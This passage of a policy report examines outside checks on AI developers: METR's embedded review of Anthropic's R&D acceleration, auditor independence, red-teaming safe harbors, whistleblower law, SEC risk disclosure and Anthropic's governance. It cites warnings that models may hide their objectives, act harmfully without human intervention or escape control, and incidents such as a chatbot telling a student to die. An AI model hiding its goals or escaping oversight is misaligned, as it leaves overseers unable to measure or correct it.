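The experiment also depended on a regulator that had numerical limits to enforce and could close a plant or cut off its electricity. Even so, about three in ten plants filed no audit report in a typical year, and the reform did not change this. AI developers mostly write their own standards. An auditor could establish that Larkspur had left out a test it promised to report, but would have less to check if Larkspur had promised very little. A more honest audit might not change Larkspur's conduct unless somebody was ready to act on it.

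### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR avoids one part of the auditor's conflict of interest because it does not charge the companies it examines. Donations fund it, though developers give it access and free use of their models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the development of new AI. If a company's models help build their successors, its technology might improve faster than outsiders or the company itself can assess the risks.

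The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying the data included test scores for internal models, figures on training compute and forecasts of how a future model would perform. Anthropic could still turn down individual requests.

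METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can often grade, and may overstate progress on messier work. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, but other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

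The assessment also let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report as less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

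METR told the public that the August report had understated the acceleration, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. No outsider could have discovered this from the published report, because "not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary of an estimate just below two.

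Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its main conclusions. METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

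METR did keep the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If Larkspur had published a similar table, its customers would at least have known that a twelfth test existed.

### Access that the company can withdraw

The August comparison shows that invited evaluators can tell the public something a company did not. They can also criticise the company and keep their access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, it relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and questions too broad to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic invited METR back that summer and gave it more access.

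In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to what its own risk assessors have. The six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and desks in its offices. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings, but it decides which facts fall into the categories it may redact. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their reasoned conclusions.

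Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. He argues that METR has too few staff, has authority over Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it, and is too close to the people it examines. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants.

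Gyges is right that refusing payment does not make an evaluator independent. METR needs access to do its work, and a developer can withhold access as easily as a fee. The friendships could matter as well, though METR does not seem afraid to disagree in its reviews of Anthropic. METR has also claimed less for itself than some of its admirers have. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, says that METR had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

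Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the work of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The daily work is similar, but a bank cannot remove its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change its conduct. If METR's team concluded that Anthropic should stop a training run, it could say so, but Anthropic could continue the run anyway.

Review by invitation also gives the public no information about companies that don't invite reviewers. METR has examined the internal models of several developers, but each agreed to take part. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A less confrontational option would be for a government official to read the unredacted version and tell the public whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusion. Anthropic would keep its secrets from competitors,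 and the public would no longer depend on a single evaluator chosen by the company.

### Deciding who counts as an auditor

The companies that signed the White House accord promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but the accord does not define who qualifies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also does not explain what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, or keep its most serious risks out of the audit, and the report might still reassure customers.

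Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assurance, so she would benefit from rules that send developers to accredited firms. She proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the auditors' work. These requirements are sensible, but an established audit firm could meet them more easily than a small research group could. But anyone can confirm her account of the accord's omissions by reading the text.

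Financial accounting offers the main precedent. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of American public companies under a nonprofit board that decides who may do the work, investigates them and fines them. Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not adopt compulsory rotation of auditors, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported it. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Accreditation can keep out incompetent firms, but the auditors who filed false readings in Gujarat were officially certified.

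A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. If developers could choose among these bodies, the most lenient might attract the most business.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could see from the level how much an audit could have uncovered, which they can't see from a simple pass. METR's work at Anthropic would fall well short of the highest level, since Anthropic could decline requests for data.

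Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Any company that expects to be examined has a stake in those rules. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and lawmakers there and elsewhere have until then to decide who may conduct them.

#### Are there enough competent auditors?

A common objection to legally requiring companies to hire auditors is that there aren't yet enough people able to do the work. METR's assessment took roughly 27 person-weeks to answer one main question about one company. At that rate, examining four kinds of risk at six companies would take more than 12 person-years. The cost would be trivial for the companies, but the evaluators would need rare skills that AI developers pay very well for.

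The shortage could also lower standards. If every developer needed an auditor by the same date, some would hire firms that could inspect paperwork but not judge whether a safety test was any good. Desai agrees that people who understand models and people who understand audits are not automatically qualified to do each other's jobs.

But many useful checks do not require an expert in frontier models. An auditor could discover Larkspur's missing test with only the full list of tests and the right to compare it with the system card. Ordinary auditors could also check whether a company reported incidents on time, restricted access to its weights or followed the approval process in its safety framework. Specialists would then have more time for questions about the models themselves. While specialists are scarce, it makes more sense to start with these narrow audits than to have none.

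### Researchers with an ordinary account

University researchers, journalists and hobbyists can test AI systems without being invited. They have no clients to lose by being too strict, and companies can't redact their findings. They usually see only what a paying customer sees, though, so they can learn how a released model behaves but not what the developer knew about it.

A company can also close researchers' accounts. Developers' terms of service commonly prohibit attempts to get around safeguards, and companies use automated systems to look for users who try. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon has to ask it for help, which looks like the behaviour the ban is meant to stop. Researchers who download an open-weight model face less of this risk because they can run it on their own computers, though its licence may still restrict them.

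In late 2023, the film artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. The company banned him, then banned the new accounts he opened to continue testing. He still published the findings with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, but another researcher might have given up after losing the first account.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that bans and legal threats were discouraging this kind of work. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Some developers run programmes that give selected researchers special access, but then the company chooses its own examiners, as the plants in Gujarat did. The paper proposed that companies make two commitments:

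- **A legal safe harbor:** the company promises not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws.
- **A technical safe harbor:** the company does not close such researchers' accounts, or at least gives them a fair way to appeal. An independent body, such as a university, could vet the researchers beforehand.

More than 350 people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter supporting the idea. The main difficulty is that a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Vetting people in advance helps because the company does not have to guess a user's intentions from a suspicious question. Researchers would also have to report a dangerous flaw to the company and give it time to respond before publishing. These conditions protect the public, but the company should not be able to use them to delay publication indefinitely.

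Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) extended the proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They recommended a standard form for reporting flaws, reporting schemes at every major developer that cover more than security bugs, and a centre to pass reports on to everyone affected. Sharing reports matters because a method that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. At present, a researcher may have to contact several developers separately and risk being banned by each.

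American law still gives such researchers little protection. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, but companies can still sue, and tests for bias or harmful advice may not count as security research. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI, reasoning that the obstacles came from companies' control over their platforms rather than from copyright law. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no federal safe harbor for AI research.

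The other protections depend mostly on companies agreeing to them. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who find security flaws, published a standard safe harbor statement that AI companies can adopt. The EU's code of practice is also voluntary but goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing as long as the evaluators follow certain rules.

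None of these protections would give a researcher access to unreleased models or internal records. Researchers can contradict a company's claims about how its product behaves, but they need help from people inside the company to find out what it chose not to disclose.

### What employees can say

A company's employees know which tests it ran, what the results were and who decided not to publish them. They already have the access that auditors must ask for. But they can lose their jobs for disclosing what they know, and confidentiality agreements may expose them to lawsuits.

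Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI also had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned, as the journalist Kelsey Piper reported at Vox. For some, that equity was worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign. After the report, Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

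A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because the laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried the employees was legal. They asked companies to create anonymous channels for raising concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to let employees speak publicly if those channels did not exist.

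#### California's whistleblower clause

SB 53 partly fills this gap. It prohibits developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell their officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter.

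If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their firing, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. These provisions make it easier to challenge a company that blames a sudden firing on poor performance.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that reduced the number of people eligible for protection and weakened other safeguards. The clause as enacted covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a hidden test result would not qualify, and neither would a contractor hired to try to break the model. The clause also does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist.

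Suppose one of Larkspur's safety testers reported the missing twelfth test to the Attorney General. The law covers her kind of job, but the test concerned an attack directed by a human, which falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. She would be protected if she reasonably believed that Larkspur had broken SB 53, for instance by ignoring a promise in its framework to publish all its tests. If Larkspur had made no such promise, the law might not protect her, even though hospitals were in danger.

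California also has an older law that protects employees in general, including engineers on other teams, when they report what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct. It might protect an engineer who reports that Larkspur broke its framework. But it does not protect someone who reports a decision that is dangerous but legal.

The public will learn only a little from these reports. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports that does not identify the people who made them. If officials investigate a report and sue, the court case could reveal much more. If they do nothing, the office may not tell anyone else what the employee took a serious risk to report.

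#### Proposals in Congress and rules in Europe

Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group in the House introduced a companion bill. It would protect contractors and current and former employees, whatever their role, from retaliation for reporting violations of federal law or failures to respond adequately to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. Anyone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and an employment contract could not waive this right.

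The bill would protect more people than California's clause, and its definition of danger is more likely to cover Larkspur's failed test. It would also apply in every state, so an employee's protection would not depend on where the developer has its offices. But Congress does not seem to have passed it by early December 2026.

In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered such breaches since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current employees. It also protects people who go public in limited circumstances, such as when officials have failed to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger.

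Even a strong whistleblower law cannot remove every reason for employees to stay silent. Many employees of AI developers own shares or options in the company, so a disclosure that reduces the company's value costs them and their colleagues money. A court can order a company to rehire a whistleblower or pay damages, but it cannot make other developers hire that person.

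## Can investors and corporate structure protect the public?

Investors protect the public mainly when harm to the public would also cost the company money. American securities law makes listed companies warn investors about serious risks and penalises misleading warnings, but a company can leave out harm that would not affect its investors. Some AI companies have written a public mission into their charters. Shareholders, trustees or state officials may be able to enforce it, but ordinary members of the public cannot.

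### What a company must tell investors

A company whose shares trade on an American stock exchange must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the markets. It must also announce certain important events on a Form 8-K within four business days. Anyone can read these filings for free. The annual report has to describe the company's material risks, including those from AI systems it sells or uses.

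A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, cite Supreme Court rulings that no numerical threshold determines materiality. For an event that may never happen, courts weigh both its probability and the size of its effect on the company.

Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, is publicly traded and has annual revenue of $10 billion. Its managers see a 10% chance that someone will exploit the flaw from the twelfth test and cause $500 million of harm to hospitals and patients, which is an expected harm of $50 million. If Larkspur thinks it would have to pay only $20 million of the $500 million, its own expected cost is $2 million, or 0.02% of its revenue. A reasonable investor might not care about that amount, so Larkspur might not have to disclose the flaw. The flaw would be more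 likely to count as material if Larkspur expected a court to make it pay for all the harm.

Before a company sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement. Misleading people in that document carries a bigger legal risk than misleading them in a blog post. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. A false blog post can also break securities law, but investors generally have to prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless. A hospital that relied on the post but owned no shares could not sue under these laws.

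The threat of liability matters because the SEC does not vouch for what companies file. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which registers its first public sale of shares, carries the standard notice on its cover that no regulator has judged whether the document is accurate.

Companies face less legal risk when they say nothing about a danger than when they describe it as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that private investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main anti-fraud rule, even if SEC rules required the missing information, although the SEC can still act. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors by describing the misuse of user data as hypothetical after it had happened. Larkspur could face a similar charge if it wrote that somebody "might" defeat its safeguards when its testers already had.

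### Which AI harms appear in filings

Some economists argue that companies need to disclose only what matters to investors, because harm to other people eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. This standard is called financial materiality. Critics prefer double materiality, under which companies also disclose serious effects on other people, even those that never cost the company money.

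In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether harm from AI shows up in the documents companies file for investors. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. They sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, security flaws and false information. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare what a company had told investors beforehand with what it told them in its next annual or quarterly report.

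Two incidents from November 2024 show how the matching worked. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors that its AI might produce "harmful content", so the researchers counted the risk as disclosed. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, which threatened their income and press freedom. Alphabet did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next report.

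In half of the 1,901 incidents, as in the Turkish one, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after. In another 44.5%, the company had already disclosed the risk type and continued to do so. Only 5.2% led a company to add a risk type it had not disclosed. Companies reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%) to investors.

Disclosure varied widely by type of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system made errors, broke down or came under attack. They disclosed it for only 2% of social harms, which the researchers defined as disinformation and surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable information, and concentration of power. A driver-assistance system that causes crashes can lead to recalls and lawsuits, but the harm from disinformation is usually spread too widely to give any one person a claim against the company.

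#### How much of this depends on the method

An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, did most of the sorting and gave a supporting quotation for each label. A smaller model independently coded samples, and the researchers resolved disagreements themselves. A person also coded 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings. Agreement between the person and the main model was 0.92 on the incidents and 0.89 on the passages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. These scores are high, but the person checked only 100 of the 9,001 incidents, and that sample may have included few of the rarer kinds.

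The results also depend on how closely a warning has to match an incident. The table shows how they changed when the researchers loosened that requirement.

| What counted as a warning | All incidents with no warning | System failures with no warning | Social harms with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same one of 24 risk types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| The same one of seven broad categories | 42% | 33% | 58% |
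| Any harm from AI | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Even under the loosest test, about a quarter of the incidents involved companies that had not told investors about any AI harm. But the gap between system failures and social harms shrinks from 65 percentage points to 13, so the most striking result depends on keeping the categories separate. The researchers have a good reason to separate them, because with only seven categories, a warning that a chatbot may give wrong answers would also count as a warning that AI could damage the news media.

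If a company warns about many risks, some warnings will match its later incidents by chance. Repeatedly shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents in a given year gives an estimate of how often this would happen. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed the risk beforehand for 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms. The actual figures were 62% and 1%. The gap also appeared within individual companies. Alphabet had disclosed the risk beforehand for 66% of its system failures and Microsoft for 60%, but neither had done so for any of its social harms.

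The matching probably makes companies look more open than they are, because a vague sentence can count as a warning. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" matched an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up. In a sample of 94 incidents that companies had covered, the matching passage described the kind of harm in 89, but almost half of those passages were about the company's AI in general or a different system.

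The study cannot show that any company broke the law, since a missing warning may mean only that the risk was not material. It also has no data on what each incident cost the company. The databases rely on news coverage, so they miss harms that no journalist reported.

#### More warnings, but little news

Companies now warn investors about AI much more often. The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Social harms are the exception, as 96% of those since the start of 2024 are still undisclosed.

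Companies seem to have begun disclosing risks in response to general attention to AI rather than to their own failures. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 times a company began disclosing a type of risk. More than a quarter were in the first three months of 2024, the first season of annual reports after a full year of ChatGPT. Only 6% were within a year of the company having an incident of that type.

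Readers also learn little about incidents that have already happened. When companies had disclosed a risk before an incident, they left the passage unchanged afterward 45% of the time and changed it without adding anything about that risk another 44% of the time. After the Gemini incident, Alphabet added "violation of rights of publicity" to its list of AI risks but added nothing about threatening messages.

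A company's size also affects what it has to disclose. When AI systems at Amazon and Apple injured workers or failed users, the companies had rarely disclosed the relevant risk beforehand. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that investors judge a risk against the whole company, so one incident may be too small to matter. A $50 million loss is 10% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but about 0.01% for one that earns $400 billion. The biggest companies can therefore cause the most harm before they have to tell investors about it.

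### Would better rules for investors help?

Strauss and colleagues studied more than 7,800 Forms 8-K that mentioned AI and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news, partly because companies also use the form to publicise deals and products. Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar pattern when they examined 8-Ks and the equivalent forms from foreign companies. Only 231 of the 9,974 passages about AI disclosed a risk of harm from it.

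Strauss and colleagues make four proposals:

- The SEC should explain which AI risks and incidents are material, such as systematic model failures or errors that affect many customers.
- Companies should report material AI incidents on Form 8-K and describe how they manage AI risks in their annual reports.
- The SEC should prosecute companies that mislead investors about AI.
- Congress should reverse changes in the 2012 JOBS Act that make it easier for large companies to stay private.

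The second proposal copies the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity, which requires companies to report a material incident within four business days of deciding it is material. Strauss and colleagues believe the rule has made reports faster and easier to compare. But Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that companies' warnings about cybersecurity were once associated with later breaches, and that this link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011. Companies had begun to include the warnings whether or not they were especially at risk. New guidance on AI could have the same effect, so the duty to report actual incidents is the more promising half of the proposal.

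Even that duty would cover only incidents that matter to investors. Larkspur would have to report an attack that made it lose a major customer, but it might not have to report one that led to patients' operations being cancelled. The SEC has declined to write AI-specific rules and relies instead on materiality.

Double materiality, which requires companies to report their effects on people and the environment as well as the issues that affect their finances, would address the gap directly. The European Union already applies it to sustainability reports, but none of the ten topics in its standards is specifically about AI. Investors would also have little reason to act on a harm that does not affect them, so a regulator, a court or voters would have to.

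#### Companies that do not have to report

Investor disclosure rules can't protect the public if a company can avoid them by staying private. Before 2012, a company with $10 million in assets generally had to start reporting to the SEC once it had 500 shareholders of record. Google and Facebook both exceeded that limit. The JOBS Act raised it to 2,000 for most purposes. Investors can also pool their money in a special purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold the shares, which can count as a single shareholder. Strauss and colleagues argue that these changes let the leading AI companies raise enormous sums without reporting publicly.

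Two of those companies have since gone public anyway. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June 2026, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI still seems to be private as of early December.

The argument still matters because these companies became powerful years before they had to report. Three quarters of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected involved no company known to file with the SEC. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company that files except Alphabet. Reversing the changes would make such companies report earlier, although they could still leave out harms that are not material.

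### What happened when mines had to report

The best evidence that investor disclosure can protect outsiders comes from American mines. In 2010, Congress required mine operators that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their financial filings. A 2017 study by Hans Christensen and colleagues, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, compared these operators' mines with mines whose owners do not report to the SEC and estimated that injuries fell by about 13%. The safety records were already on a government website, so putting them in front of investors seems to have made a difference by itself.

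Unlike current AI disclosure, the mining rule makes mine operators report specific facts, such as citations from federal inspectors and deaths, whether or not they consider them material. Those facts come from official inspections, as the restaurant hygiene grades did, and AI developers have no equivalent record. The study is therefore good evidence for making companies report a fixed list of facts, but weak evidence for letting them describe the risks they consider material.

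A general warning might even make an incident less costly for the company. According to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that risk. Investors may have allowed for it. If so, a company can soften the financial penalty by adding a sentence to its annual report, without making its product safer.

Several companies have changed their conduct after AI incidents, but mostly under pressure from someone other than investors. Cruise, a self-driving car company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Facebook shut down its face recognition system eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore suggest that governments fine companies for harms that now cost them nothing. A large enough fine would make the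 harm financially material, so companies would have to disclose it to investors.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, gave the public its first detailed view of the company's finances. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. These figures matter even to people who will never own shares, because a company with such large commitments needs its revenue to keep growing, which makes it expensive to delay a model for safety reasons.

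He also found that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI. The company had discussed this kind of research before, but here it told investors that it expected to lose to its rivals if the research failed.

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 describe risks. The company warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It tells investors that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also acknowledges the risk of relying on misaligned models for its own research. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

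Anthropic also warns in its filing that AI could concentrate wealth and power in ways that harm society. Allmendinger and colleagues found that listed companies had almost never disclosed this type of risk. Anthropic's filing came too late for their study, but it shows that companies can choose to disclose social harms.

Readers disagree about how frank the warnings are. Nolan called them perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary. Both can be right, because few other companies mention human extinction at all, and Anthropic's leaders have been blunter about it elsewhere. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

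A risk factor can frankly warn investors that Anthropic's models may escape its control, but it doesn't commit the company to do anything about it. The warning also helps protect the company, because investors who lose money will find it harder to argue that they weren't told. Stavros Gadinis argued in *Berkeley Law professor* (Gadinis, 2026) that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". The company does have some machinery in its legal form and voting rules.

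### Who can enforce a public mission?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so under Delaware law its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The benefit Anthropic's charter names is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

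Public benefit corporation status mainly gives directors permission to put the public first. Gadinis used Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run the site, they would have had to accept his offer, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. The directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh other considerations against the price.

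Making unwilling directors put the public first is much harder. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A pension fund could easily meet that test at Anthropic. But it would probably lose unless the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest, or made a decision that no person of sound judgment would approve.

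If Larkspur were a public benefit corporation, its directors would have to consider the patient whose operation the hospital postponed. But she could not sue them if they didn't. Under the law, directors owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit.

Public benefit corporations also choose how to measure their own success. Delaware requires them to report to shareholders at least every two years, but the board sets the objectives and the standards for judging them. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. There is little precedent because the other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because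 it is a public benefit corporation. They would do so only if they expected the mission to sometimes reduce profits.

#### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. The current members include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and one seat is empty.

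The table shows how the votes are divided now that Anthropic has gone public. It is based on the prospectus cover and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Shares | Who holds them | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | 49.9% on most matters |
| Class F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters, including electing the directors the Trust does not choose |
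| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| Class N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

Anthropic's seven co-founders own about a tenth of the company, but they would win a vote by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every Class A share voted against them. Anthropic tells investors that holders of Class A shares generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. The founders' control does not shrink if they sell or give away their shares. It ends only when fewer than three of the seven have belonged to the founders' company for 90 days. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, their votes follow the public's vote.

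This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who want it to take more risks for profit, but it equally protects the founders from investors who want the company to take fewer. The pension fund that owned shares in Larkspur could at least vote against Larkspur's directors. As a shareholder in Anthropic, the same fund could do little except complain, sue or sell.

The Trust has real power because it can replace most of the board, for example if the trustees concluded that the directors were ignoring a serious danger. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He also considers the trustees experts in good governance rather than in AI safety.

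The Trust's designers wrote in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could override it, and that the required majority would grow over time. They called the Trust a "modest experiment". A later critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that the details were unclear and that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The prospectus answers some of these questions by showing that the Trust now has the right to choose most of the directors. Outsiders can't know whether the Trust would use that right against the founders until it seriously disagrees with them.

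The same critique quotes the Trust's designers, who said its terms can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Everyone else is a beneficiary of the mission but cannot enforce it. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that at the market debut, Amodei said an obsession with safety and public benefit had been in Anthropic's "DNA from the start". The public mostly has to trust him and the other founders to maintain that commitment.

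#### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI is a public benefit corporation too, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. Under the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025, the Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is stricter than the ordinary balancing duty, which lets directors weigh safety against profit.

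The Foundation's independence is limited because nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began, so they would have had to overrule themselves. But as a charity, the Foundation answers to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who negotiated the terms of the restructuring and can go to court if a charity abandons its purpose. Voters in both states elect their attorney general, whereas Anthropic's trustees and founders are not accountable to voters. A patient harmed by one of OpenAI's models could ask an attorney general to act, but could not require it.

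## Can lawsuits and insurance make companies pay for harm?

Lawsuits can make AI companies pay when their products injure an identifiable person, who does not need to own shares in the company to sue. But as of early December 2026, no American court seems to have ordered a leading developer to pay damages for a death or injury linked to its AI. The best-known cases have settled or are awaiting trial. Insurance could make companies pay for risks in advance, but some insurers are excluding AI from their policies, and the worst accidents could cost more than any insurer has.

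### How liability changes a company's choice

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, turns an externality into a cost for the company that could have prevented it. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, can spend $2 million on a safeguard that removes a 1% chance of $500 million in harm to strangers. The expected harm is $5 million, so society gains $3 million if Larkspur buys the safeguard. The table shows what a company interested only in its own costs would do.

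| | Most that Larkspur could pay | Expected payment without the safeguard | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $0 | No |
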